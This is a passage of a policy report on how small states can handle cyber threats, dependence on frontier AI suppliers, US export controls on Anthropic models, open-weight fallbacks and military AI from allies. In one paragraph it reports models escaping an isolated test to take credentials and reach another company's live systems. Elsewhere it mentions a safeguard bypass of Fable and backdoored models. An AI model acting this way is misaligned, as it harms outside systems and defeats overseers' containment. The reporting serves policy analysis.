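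RUSI expects many organisations to rely in the short term on tools from frontier AI firms. These tools are probably better at cyber defence, but another government can cut off access to them. Passwords, backups and updates don't carry that risk, which is another reason to pay for them first.

### Whether basic security is still enough

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI lets attackers exploit existing gaps on a larger scale but does not yet get them in "where cyber-hygiene is sound". This fits the FortiGate case well, in which the attacker had AI help with everything but still failed against networks with basic protections.

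But that attacker was a criminal with little skill who could move on to an easier victim. A state that wants a particular ministry's files won't give up after the first failure, and it can use experts and better models against the same target.

The newest models have also found flaws that nobody knew about, so no update could have fixed them. Anthropic says an early version of its strongest model found serious flaws in all the major browsers and operating systems without human help. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had obtained credentials, identified an unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards in a test that was supposed to be isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski reasonably treat this as a failure to contain the models, but the incident is also hard to reconcile with their claim about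 sound hygiene, unless Hugging Face had neglected something basic.

Better models also give defenders less time to install security updates. Attackers can learn from each update roughly where the flaw was, but they used to need considerable skill to turn that into an attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that one of its two authors did so for several serious flaws within hours, using a 2024 model and public information. A two-week deadline for updates, which most British businesses don't have, is therefore too long for a machine exposed to the internet. The number of updates is also likely to grow, because programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing use AI to find flaws so that developers can fix them. These programmes should make software safer in the long run, but they give a ministry with two technicians more updates to install every week.

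Basic security is probably still enough against most criminals, provided it now includes updating exposed machines within a day or two, but it isn't enough against a hostile state with access to frontier models. A small government facing such a state should assume that some intrusions will succeed and put any new money into limiting the damage. It can keep its most sensitive files on machines with no internet connection, and separate the computers that run the power grid from those that handle office email. Power and port workers can also practise operating by hand, which takes some working days each year but helps even if defenders don't find a flaw before attackers do.

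## Access to frontier AI and the risk of losing it

A ministry can change its passwords without anyone's permission, but it needs one of the strongest AI models to find unknown flaws in its own software before an attacker does. In 2026, the companies that make those models decided who could use them for that work.

### Who got Mythos, and who can apply now

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to only about 50 organisations, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. According to Chatham House, the programme, Project Glasswing, began with twelve named partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and over 40 unnamed ones. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that members searched their own code and found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months. That is about 200 per member, all of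 which need to be checked and fixed.

AISI tested Mythos in April, and British banks got access to it at the end of the month, according to Computer Weekly. Other governments had to ask for access. The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* reported that euro-area finance ministers demanded it after discovering that no EU institution could see what the model was finding.

On 2 June Anthropic expanded access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* named Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. The United States and Britain bring the total to 16, so the list may be complete. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access. India was the only country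 on the list that isn't rich, and no country on it was in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

A country could be on the list without its government having access to the model. In South Korea, the new members included Samsung and SK Telecom. Fewer than ten Indian organisations were given access, some of them government agencies, according to Asia Insurance Post's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026).

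Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with a limited number of places. But fewer than twenty countries have more than 100 million inhabitants, so a small state's tax system or identity database could not qualify on that basis.

Small states still benefit from fixes to shared software such as browsers, but the programme does much less for software that only one country uses. FinDev Gateway (2026) raises concerns about the small banks, microfinance lenders and mobile money operators that serve poor people. According to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats*, the IMF has warned that attackers may target regions with weaker defences. Its head, Kristalina Georgieva, said rich countries must find a way to help poorer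 ones defend themselves, and told governments to budget for fixing flaws.

OpenAI released a comparable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to selected users shortly after Mythos. OpenAI gave the European Commission access and offered "trusted access" to security teams it had verified. It released its general model, GPT-5.5, to a larger group of partners than had received Mythos.

Access has since become easier. In October 2026 Anthropic opened three levels of access to security teams that pass its checks (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Teams can now apply through this programme for Mythos 5.2, the version released in November. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that restrict cybersecurity work.

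Passing the checks matters more than having the newest model. Mythos 5.2 scored 90 per cent on a test of rediscovering known flaws, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The cheaper Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 81 per cent, slightly better than the previous Mythos.

Price is a smaller obstacle. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes. A million lines of code is roughly ten million tokens, so reading it once costs about $80, although a thorough search takes many readings. A poor government may find it harder to pass the checks. SecurityWeek reported that in August Anthropic was expanding Glasswing alongside US government partners and required members to meet strict security standards. The ministries that would gain most from the model, those with old computers and no security staff, are the least likely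 to meet such standards.

Using Mythos also means trusting Anthropic with sensitive information. By default the company keeps what users send for 30 days to check for misuse, so it may hold a record of unfixed flaws in a government's systems.

### The American directive of June 2026

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to vetted groups. Researchers then reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and make it identify exploitable flaws. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* traces the government's concern to this report, which came from Amazon. Anthropic disputed the report's importance and said the method did not unlock the abilities reserved for Mythos.

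On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Anthropic then needed a licence before it gave either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

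Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, as did the US National Security Agency. Older Anthropic models such as Opus 4.8 kept working, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Customers that could switch quickly therefore had an alternative.

The letter's legal basis was weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds for the letter. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but nobody had used it to require licences for all foreigners.

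The department was also treating remote use of a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using cloud software from abroad was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. When the department sent the letter, Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests the department may not already have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

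A second letter, on 26 June, restored access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access. Anthropic described them as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI said that after talks with officials it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group, and that it had told the government who was in the group.

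The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported trick more than 99 per cent of the time. Foreign users could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, about nineteen days after losing it. In September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (The News International, *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing*, 2026).

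French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. But allies did not distance themselves from Washington. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, which France had at first opposed.

Woodward and Rogoyski note that Washington published no criteria for the restriction and at first made no exception for allies. They expect Washington to use this power again. Other leading developers have reportedly agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Mayer Brown says officials may have been worried about one model's hacking abilities and not have meant to claim authority over AI models in general.

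The nineteen days may mislead small states about what a deliberate cut-off would be like. The June order also hurt American companies and agencies, which gave Washington good reason to end it quickly. An order against one country would be much easier to carry out, because AI companies already refuse service by location. It would not hurt American users, so few people in Washington would press for its repeal.

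### What an access guarantee can promise

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI. The supplier may raise prices or offer a worse product. It may ration the service when computing power is scarce, much as oil exporters limit supply. Or it may cut the country off completely.

Ordinary contracts help with the first risk, especially if the customer can move to a competitor. A government can prepare to switch by building its software so that one model can replace another. Rationing is harder to prevent, since a supplier can always blame a real shortage, but buying from data centres in several countries makes it less damaging. A commercial contract gives very little protection against a cut-off, because the company can't refuse an order from its own government.

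Leicht therefore wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with the developers, covering public services and private firms. Woodward and Rogoyski would also ask Washington for published criteria, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and compensation. Advance consultation is probably worth the most to a small state because it gives warning. Two weeks' notice might be enough for a hospital to move its systems to another model, whereas compensation a year after losing access would do little to help it.

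Even close allies have found such promises hard to obtain. Leicht thought much of a technology agreement between Britain and the United States pointed in the right direction, but it had stalled by the time he wrote. Access can also come with conditions, such as the UAE's limits on cooperation with China. Such conditions conflict with Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to keep at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, as well as an open-weight model.

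An abandoned American rule suggests that most states could expect only limited access to AI chips. The rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies would have received preferential treatment, and countries under arms embargoes would have got almost nothing. Everyone else, including most small and lower-income states, would have faced caps on how much computing power they could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule before its main parts took effect.

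Leicht expects countries that import AI to gain leverage from industries that the United States needs, as the Netherlands could from its machines for making advanced chips. A country with no such industry would have to negotiate as part of a bloc. Chatham House, too, prefers coordination to alignment with one superpower, because alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

### Running open-weight models at home

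Running a trained model, known as inference, costs far less than training one. The first row of this table is a calculation explained below. The EU figure comes from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), and the rest are Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates.

| Remedy | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Computers to run one copy of Kimi K3 | $2 million to $3 million |
| Adapting an open model to a national language or a particular job | Under $10 million per model |
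| Staff to test and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Enough computing to run models for a government and its critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Up to seven shared EU "gigafactories" | €30 billion |
| Training one frontier model in late 2027 | $1 billion to $3 billion |

A fairly poor government could afford a model that no foreign company can switch off. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer, Moonshot, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. In a frontier cluster, each chip and its share of the equipment costs $30,000 to $50,000, so 64 chips would cost between $1.9 million and $3.2 million. They would draw about 100 kilowatts, which most capital cities can supply. A small buyer would pay more per chip, and one copy of the model could serve only a limited number of officials at once.

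The government would still need foreign chips. According to the Center for a New American Security, more than half of the national AI projects it tracks have an American partner. The center concludes in its index that building national data centres mostly moves a country's dependence from American cloud companies to American chip makers. However, chips that have already arrived generally keep working after the exporting country stops selling them, so losing access to new chips would do harm more slowly than losing a cloud service.

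A model somewhat behind the frontier is good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which updates to install first. It is less useful for finding unknown flaws, and Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models in July's hacking tests. Leicht is therefore only partly right that a country can't stockpile AI capability. A government can stockpile today's capability, but its value against a determined attacker will fall as newer models come out.

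The best open-weight models are Chinese, which brings different risks. Beijing could tell its companies to stop publishing new models, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. It's also hard to rule out that a developer has trained a model to misbehave in rare circumstances, such as by writing insecure code for a particular customer. A government can reduce that danger by running the model on an isolated network and having people check its output before anything important depends on it.

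The United States is also putting pressure on Chinese open-weight models. After reports in July that Washington might restrict access to them, an association writing for 179 founders and companies asked it not to. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other firms argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic made the opposite case to officials that week. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open models a security risk. According to The Record, their report recommended barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

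A report by two committee chairs isn't law, and a ban on federal contractors using the models wouldn't bind a ministry in Nairobi. A ban might still affect the ministry indirectly, because American cloud companies might stop offering the models and Washington might make trade or chip sales conditional on avoiding them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping a copy of the model on local machines, since a download site can close as easily as a cloud service. They also note that a June presidential memorandum told American national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems, so Washington evidently considers it dangerous to depend on one supplier itself.

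### Shared computing and national frontier models

Several states could share a data centre that none of them could afford alone. The EU has the largest plan of this kind. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors. Earlier plans gave each site about 100,000 chips, so seven sites would have about 700,000. That is only somewhat more than the 550,000 at Colossus 2, one of the data centres of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

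Brookings blames much of Europe's slowness on governments competing over who will host the computers and whose companies will benefit. Smaller groups of states might find this easier because they would need far less. For a few million dollars each, ten states could buy enough chips to run several copies of a large open-weight model. They would need to agree in advance on how to divide the computing time if all were attacked at once. They would also need a second site, because a drone strike on a single shared building could leave every member without it.

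Washington may object to sharing arrangements that it doesn't lead. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI, but could not establish whether officials would send it. According to Brookings, the draft described Pax Silica membership as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, but the wording could also apply to an independent group of small states.

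A state that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying to train new models. Suppose it trains one for $1 billion in 2027. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, as they have since 2020, the next model will cost $3.5 billion in 2028, and its successor will cost about $12 billion in 2029. Growth may slow as developers run short of electricity and money, but a state that skips a year will still fall behind.

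Leicht thinks a failing national project can do more harm than having none, because it fails slowly. Its managers report progress, ministers don't want to admit they wasted the money, and the government puts off negotiating access to foreign models. The government may also make officials use the inferior product to create demand for it. But Leicht sees a use for a developer somewhat behind the frontier, such as France's Mistral, if several allies keep it in business as a shared fallback.

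### The case for owning more

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that, to be sovereign, states need assured access to good enough models, a fallback for when that access fails, and people who can run both. They don't think states need to own frontier models.

Supporters of sovereign AI, broadly national control over how a country develops and uses AI, reply that a country with no AI capacity of its own cannot make anyone keep a promise of access. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool enough capacity to keep their dependence on the United States or China from becoming subordination. The concern includes both cyberattacks and the possibility that foreign companies could come to run essential systems in health, industry and politics. Europe built its Galileo satellite navigation system for a similar reason.

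Supporters can also point to some success. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, by its science ministry's count, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. These models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones, but a country that has trained them has engineers who can judge a foreign model, adapt it and, in an emergency, replace it.

The two sides disagree less than the word "sovereign" suggests. Brookings doesn't expect middle powers to match the United States or China, and it accepts open-weight models as a fallback. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper that argues for sovereign AI, proposes that countries specialise in part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with others or use AI from several countries. None of these options requires a national frontier model.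 The main disagreement is over how much to spend on spare capacity. Brookings proposes several hundred billion dollars over several years, which might make sense for a coalition with large industries to protect but is of little use to a country whose whole budget is a few billion.

Woodward and Rogoyski are convincing about training, but their hope for assured access looks weaker, especially for small states. Britain has close ties to Washington, a respected testing institute and £2 billion committed to public computing, yet British users still lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski propose nothing that would stop an American government determined to cut off a particular country.

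A small state should set up a local model as a fallback before it spends much effort on guarantees of access to a foreign one. It should also test the fallback regularly. Switching off the foreign model for a day would show which services stop and whether staff know how to start the local one.

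## Alliances, suppliers and security guarantees

A locally run AI model can keep a ministry working when a foreign supplier cuts off service, but it won't stop an invasion. Many weaker states rely on extended deterrence, a stronger state's promise to defend them that is meant to discourage attacks. The promise is hard to believe because the protector would have to accept losses to defend another state's territory. During the Cold War, the United States made its promise more believable by keeping some 300,000 troops in Europe, so that a Soviet attack would have killed Americans on the first day.

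AI support from an ally can make a weak state's army much better without making the ally any more likely to fight. If the ally's engineers send target data from another continent, an invasion puts none of them in danger, and they can stop sending it without bringing anyone home.

### Abandonment and entrapment

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) describes two fears that allies have to balance, abandonment and entrapment, terms he credits to Michael Mandelbaum. A state is abandoned when its ally breaks a specific promise, such as a promise to send troops, and entrapped when its ally pulls it into a war over interests the state doesn't share. Reducing one risk usually increases the other. A small state that ties itself closely to its protector is harder to abandon but less able to stay out of the protector's wars.

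Snyder also explains why a protector may keep its promise vague. A firm promise deters the enemy better, but a vague one gives the protector more influence over its ally, which can't take help for granted. Dependence was also unequal in NATO, where the European members needed American protection directly, while the United States needed them only indirectly, to contain Soviet power.

A supplier can easily cut back AI support without openly breaking a promise, by slowing a service, making a model slightly less accurate or bringing back an older version. Gupta calls this a "soft kill switch" and warns that a delay of 200 milliseconds could ruin a strike. The effect of such a delay depends on the task. A Shahed drone covers about ten metres in that time, so an interceptor steered by a distant data centre could miss it, but the delay would make no difference to a target list that takes minutes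 to prepare. A small loss of accuracy is more dangerous because users may not notice it, although an army could check for it by running the same test images through the system every week.

AI may make entrapment more likely by making war look easier to the stronger ally. The European Leadership Network's *AI enables strategic stupidity. That should terrify Europe* (2026) argues that AI-enabled sensing and targeting let American forces carry out missions that once seemed impossibly dangerous. Its examples are the war in Iran and the January 2026 raid on Caracas that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Sharing data can also involve a small state in an attack without its consent, since an image it supplied to protect its own coast might help someone choose a target elsewhere.

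Small allies have traditionally held back larger ones through consultation, which takes time. In 1999 NATO governments could object to individual targets in Serbia, and France blocked some. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warned that faster combat would strain the way allies make decisions together. To have a lawyer spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day, a government would need 21 lawyers working eight-hour shifts. A small ally would do better to agree in advance on the kinds of targets it won't help strike.

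### NATO's Maven

NATO's operational headquarters committed to Palantir's Maven Smart System in April 2025, during transatlantic disputes over tariffs and Ukraine, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to a NATO (2026) statement dated August on its Joint Warfare Centre's site. NATO has also cleared it for classified networks.

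All 32 NATO members have access to the system, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. Small members such as Estonia and Albania benefit most, because they could hardly have built such a system alone. However, Colonel Arnel David, the American who directs the programme, told Forces News that the generals and admirals understand it but many officers of his own rank would rather stick with PowerPoint.

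In SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, David also says that NATO has full sovereignty over its Maven system: it owns the data, runs the system on its own servers and controls every software update. A Palantir employee gave the magazine a similar account. Both have an interest in reassuring Europeans, but if they are right, NATO has good protection against a sudden cut-off, because Palantir couldn't stop the software by closing an account. The system also works with models from France's Mistral and from Meta, which has released many open-weight models. An order like the American directive of June 2026 would not affect copies already on NATO's servers.

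NATO is less well protected against a slow decline in the Palantir software it uses. Palantir's engineers know the code best, and Washington could require them to get a licence before sending Europe a new version. The software's map would also show much less without American satellites and intercepted signals. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British operations, told The Times that NATO would use Palantir if it had to fight, according to the Italian outlet Start Magazine. NATO's announcement of the June milestone didn't mention the company.

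NATO's Maven offers some protection against entrapment. A member can tag an image "not for targeting", and the software then keeps it out of the targeting process. This is safer than a written warning, which an officer might overlook. But the tag works only inside NATO's system, so it doesn't control what the United States does with the same image in its own version of Maven, which it used against Iran.

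### The case for European military AI

Estonia borders Russia and has about 1.4 million people, so it has more reason than most countries to keep American forces close. Even so, its International Centre for Defence and Security (2026) argued in November that Europeans must be able to use military AI without the United States. It thinks they need advanced models to coordinate operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and American companies dominate the market for those models. Europeans also assumed that the weapons they bought from the United States would comply with NATO's principles for responsible AI. The centre says the second Trump administration has since abandoned many of the concerns behind those principles.

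*Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy that aims to put frontier models into military use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. A European army that takes six months to review a model would have to skip its review or use older software than the US military. Ariga compares this to the American F-35 fighter, which depends on software that Washington controls. European operators have worried that Washington could ground their aircraft by withholding updates.

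American officials have also told Europe to take primary responsibility for its own conventional defence. The Greek think tank ELIAMEP cites statements by Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in February 2025 and Under Secretary Elbridge Colby in February 2026. NATO announced that month that Europeans would lead its three operational commands, though an American remains the top commander, according to Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

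The centre's claim that Europe needs advanced models is less convincing. Maven's early gains came without a frontier model, so European forces could probably do a great deal with Mistral's models and open-weight ones. These forces' shortage of satellites and long-range missiles may matter more. The GLOBSEC US Foundation warns that allied forces could be less ready in a crisis if NATO and EU efforts decouple without coordination. Europeans can reduce that risk by keeping common data formats while buying software they can run on their own.

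Snyder's theory also implies a risk that the United States will find it easier to leave a Europe that can defend itself. But Washington is already asking Europe to do more, so remaining dependent is unlikely to persuade it to stay. The European effort would give small states outside Europe another possible supplier, but no promise of defence.

### Starlink near Crimea and Kherson

In 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards Russian ships at Crimea. The drones used Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, but lost their connection and washed ashore. According to a widely repeated account, Musk ordered his engineers to turn Starlink off during the attack.

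Snopes (2023) traces this story to an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which Isaacson then corrected. He wrote that the Ukrainians mistakenly thought coverage reached Crimea and asked Musk to enable it for the attack, and that Musk refused because he feared a major war. The Washington Post's correction, quoted by The Daily Wire, differs slightly, saying that Musk had "already disabled" coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast before the attack began. Musk says the service had never been active there. He later added that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from activating it without government approval, and that he would have done so if the president had told him to. Snopes asked the US Treasury to confirm the sanctions claim but had no reply by publication.

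The accounts now agree that Ukraine asked for coverage and Musk refused, but they disagree about whether he had cut it off earlier. Either way, Ukraine's planners launched the attack without knowing where the network ended. Asking SpaceX beforehand would have revealed the plan to the company, but an unarmed boat with a Starlink terminal could have tested the route.

If the reporting is right, a second case fits the famous story better. In *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, Zadorozhnyy writes that three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Musk had coverage cut near Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to surround a Russian force. Liza Brovko of the Ukrainian outlet Babel adds that engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones stopped working and artillery units had trouble coordinating. A Ukrainian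 military source blamed the outage for the failed encirclement, though Ukraine retook the area in November 2022. SpaceX did not publicly confirm the report, and Musk has denied ever disabling the terminals.

Ukraine was still much better off with Starlink than without it, since it had no other network that could connect so many units at the front. But any operation that depended on Starlink also needed a second way to communicate.

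Governments can withdraw help as abruptly as companies can. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate. It also suspended Ukraine's access to a US government platform that supplied commercial satellite images.

### Planet Labs and images of Iran

Planet Labs at first delayed its images of the Iran war by 96 hours, and then by 14 days, according to The Wire. On 4 April 2026 it told customers that, at the US government's request, it would indefinitely withhold those dating back to 9 March (Shakil (2026), *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Customers could still get images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

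Planet's email, quoted by The Free Press Journal, said that Washington had asked companies to do this voluntarily. But Arab News' *US satellite imagery firm announces blackout on Middle East war pics* (2026) notes that American law lets the government restrict American satellite companies for reasons of security or foreign policy. A company therefore has good reason to comply. Changing to another American supplier might not have helped, because Vantor, formerly Maxar, was already limiting who could buy images of parts of the Middle East, although it told Reuters that the government had not contacted it.

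Planet had restored its Middle East images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). By November, satellite companies faced new demands, according to a New York Times report summarised in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). On 2 December the Israeli news site NEWSru reported that companies were again restricting images of the region, and that American officials feared Iran was using the images to target US bases.

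Washington may have wanted both to protect its bases and to hide the results of its strikes. A delay of a few days protects aircraft and launchers, which move, but does little to protect hangars. An indefinite ban can also prevent Iran from checking what it hit and everyone else from checking what the United States hit. Iran may still have gotten images, since some specialists told Reuters that it could obtain them through American adversaries.

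A neighbouring state that relied on Planet to watch its border would have lost routine access during the most dangerous weeks. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images, but each pixel covers ten metres, so a missile launcher would be only one or two pixels long. Germany has bought exclusive use of some satellite capacity from Planet's German subsidiary, with the data stored in Europe (Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026)). That gives Germany more control, though the parent company is still American and the contract serves civilian agencies. Poorer states have a cheaper model in Ukraine, where a charity paid about $16 million in 2022 for the use of one of the Finnish company ICEYE's radar satellites and a year's access to the others. A few small states could share that kind of contract.

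### Choices for states without an ally

A state outside any alliance can build closer ties with the United States by joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, as India did in February 2026. An American official described the coalition as a rejection of "weaponized dependency", but Gupta thinks India accepted a managed form of dependence, with terms set in Washington. The coalition is not a defence pact, so it doesn't oblige anyone to fight for a member.

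Ariga is more hopeful because the United States needs its partners' minerals, factories and equipment, and those partners could demand common safety standards in return. Like other bargains over access to AI, this one is open only to countries with an industry that Washington needs. Ariga also argues that Washington can't easily do without a particular supplier, citing the Pentagon's continued use of Claude after banning it. The Pentagon later replaced Claude, which weakens that argument.

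China can provide weapons and AI with fewer political conditions. It supplies most of Pakistan's imported arms, and Pakistani pilots used Chinese fighters and missiles to shoot down Indian aircraft in May 2025. But China's only formal defence treaty is with North Korea. The 25-year cooperation agreement Iran signed with China in 2021 contained no promise of defence. A small state that equips its army with Chinese systems may also lose access to American ones.

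Buying weapons from several countries limits the harm any one of them can do. Turkey has sold its Bayraktar TB2 drone to more than 30 countries, including some of the poorest in West Africa. But Turkey also depends on foreign suppliers. Canada stopped exporting the drone's cameras in 2020 after Azerbaijan used them in Nagorno-Karabakh, and Turkey had to replace them with its own. A buyer should ask where the important parts come from as well as who sells the finished weapon.

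Using several suppliers also makes it harder to connect their equipment. India bought Rafale fighters from France but did not get the source code for the radar and mission computer, so according to Gupta it needs French permission to add its own weapons. A small air force with two kinds of aircraft also needs two sets of spare parts and two training programmes.

Two enemies may depend on the same supplier. Gupta points out that if both sides in a border war run their systems on Amazon's cloud, no treaty requires the company to treat them equally or give notice before cutting either off. A state can at least find out which companies its likely opponent uses and keep its most important military systems off their services.

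Middle powers could also pool money for satellites, drones and software, and let smaller states join. Chatham House (2026) expects a more varied AI market to reduce dependence on a few countries and firms, but it also sees a risk of competing political blocs. A pool is useful in a war only if its members are willing to supply one another during it. In 2022, for example, Switzerland refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine because of its neutrality laws.

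A neutral state avoids being drawn into an ally's war, but it has no ally to defend it. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 although Prussia and the other great powers had guaranteed its neutrality. Finland and Sweden gave up military non-alignment after Russia invaded Ukraine. Under a 1907 convention, a neutral state may let warring countries use its telegraph and telephone cables, as long as any restrictions apply equally to both sides. Nobody has settled whether this covers a data centre that runs one side's AI targeting software. A neutral government can avoid the question if the data centre's contract bars foreign militaries from using it.

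### Hosting foreign bases and data centres

Hosting American forces tied the security of Saudi Arabia and the UAE to a war they had publicly tried to avoid. In January 2026, both countries said they would not let anyone attack Iran from their territory or airspace. Iran attacked them anyway, along with other states that host American forces, and its targets in the UAE included commercial data centres.

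The same bases may deter other attacks, and they bring air defences that small states can't afford. Whether a base makes a country safer depends on who threatens it. Kuwait has reason to value American troops because Iraq invaded it in 1990. A country with no hostile neighbour may gain little from a base and still become a target.

A host can ask for some control over how its ally uses a base on its territory. Under a 1960 agreement, the United States must consult Japan before launching combat operations from bases there, except to defend Japan. This doesn't give Japan a veto, and a small state may find even a right to be consulted difficult to obtain. A host could also insist that the deal include air defences for nearby towns and power stations. If the ally uses a data centre there for military AI, the host would also need a say over the remote operations it supports, since a data centre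 can help choose targets thousands of kilometres away without any aircraft leaving the country.

### Promises not to exploit an AI lead

Patell and Guest examine how the United States, if it had a large lead in AI, might convince other nuclear powers that it would not use that lead to threaten their survival. They want to keep a frightened rival from starting a war before the lead becomes decisive.

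Part of Patell and Guest's answer is that an American president could make a public commitment, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. This works only if the damage would exceed whatever the United States stood to gain. They identify two problems that AI makes worse. Damage that looks large today may look small to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The people in charge may also change, or come to want different things once they have overwhelming power.

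The United States could also offer a "foreclosure guarantee", a step that would make it very hard, or impossible, for it to use its lead in AI to destroy another country's independence. This would be much more convincing than a speech, but the most effective versions depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

Partial reassurance may be enough to dissuade a nuclear rival from going to war. Suppose its leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get there, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then attack their independence. The combined risk is 10 per cent. If American promises cut the 40 per cent to 20, the combined risk falls to 5 per cent, which might be too low to justify a nuclear war.

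This reasoning is of little help to a small state. Such a state can't threaten a preventive war, so the United States gains much less by reassuring it. The promise would also cover only threats to a country's survival, so the United States could bomb a small state's air bases or cut off its software and still claim to have kept its word.

Verifiable chips might make a broader promise possible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor would let outsiders verify claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. The paper lists "sovereignty guarantees" among the possible uses. In principle, a leading state could prove that its large data centres run only approved models, including models trained to refuse to help conquer other countries.

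Small states could not inspect such chips well themselves, but a version in which two rival blocs each build a security processor for the same device might suit them. The device would lock if the processors gave different results, so other countries could trust it as long as the blocs didn't collude. That assumption is reasonable for a country worried about only one bloc, but less so if Washington and Beijing agreed to divide the world between them.

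Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding an altered chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model, so they add factory inspections, chip tracking and intelligence work. Even then, inspectors could not tell from the chips how people used a model's answers, such as whether they used a map of a country's bridges to plan flood relief or an invasion.

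Detecting a broken promise doesn't ensure that anyone will punish it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. When Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, everybody could see the violation, but the United States and Britain had not promised to fight. A state without nuclear weapons or powerful allies would have even less chance of making a leading AI power keep its word.

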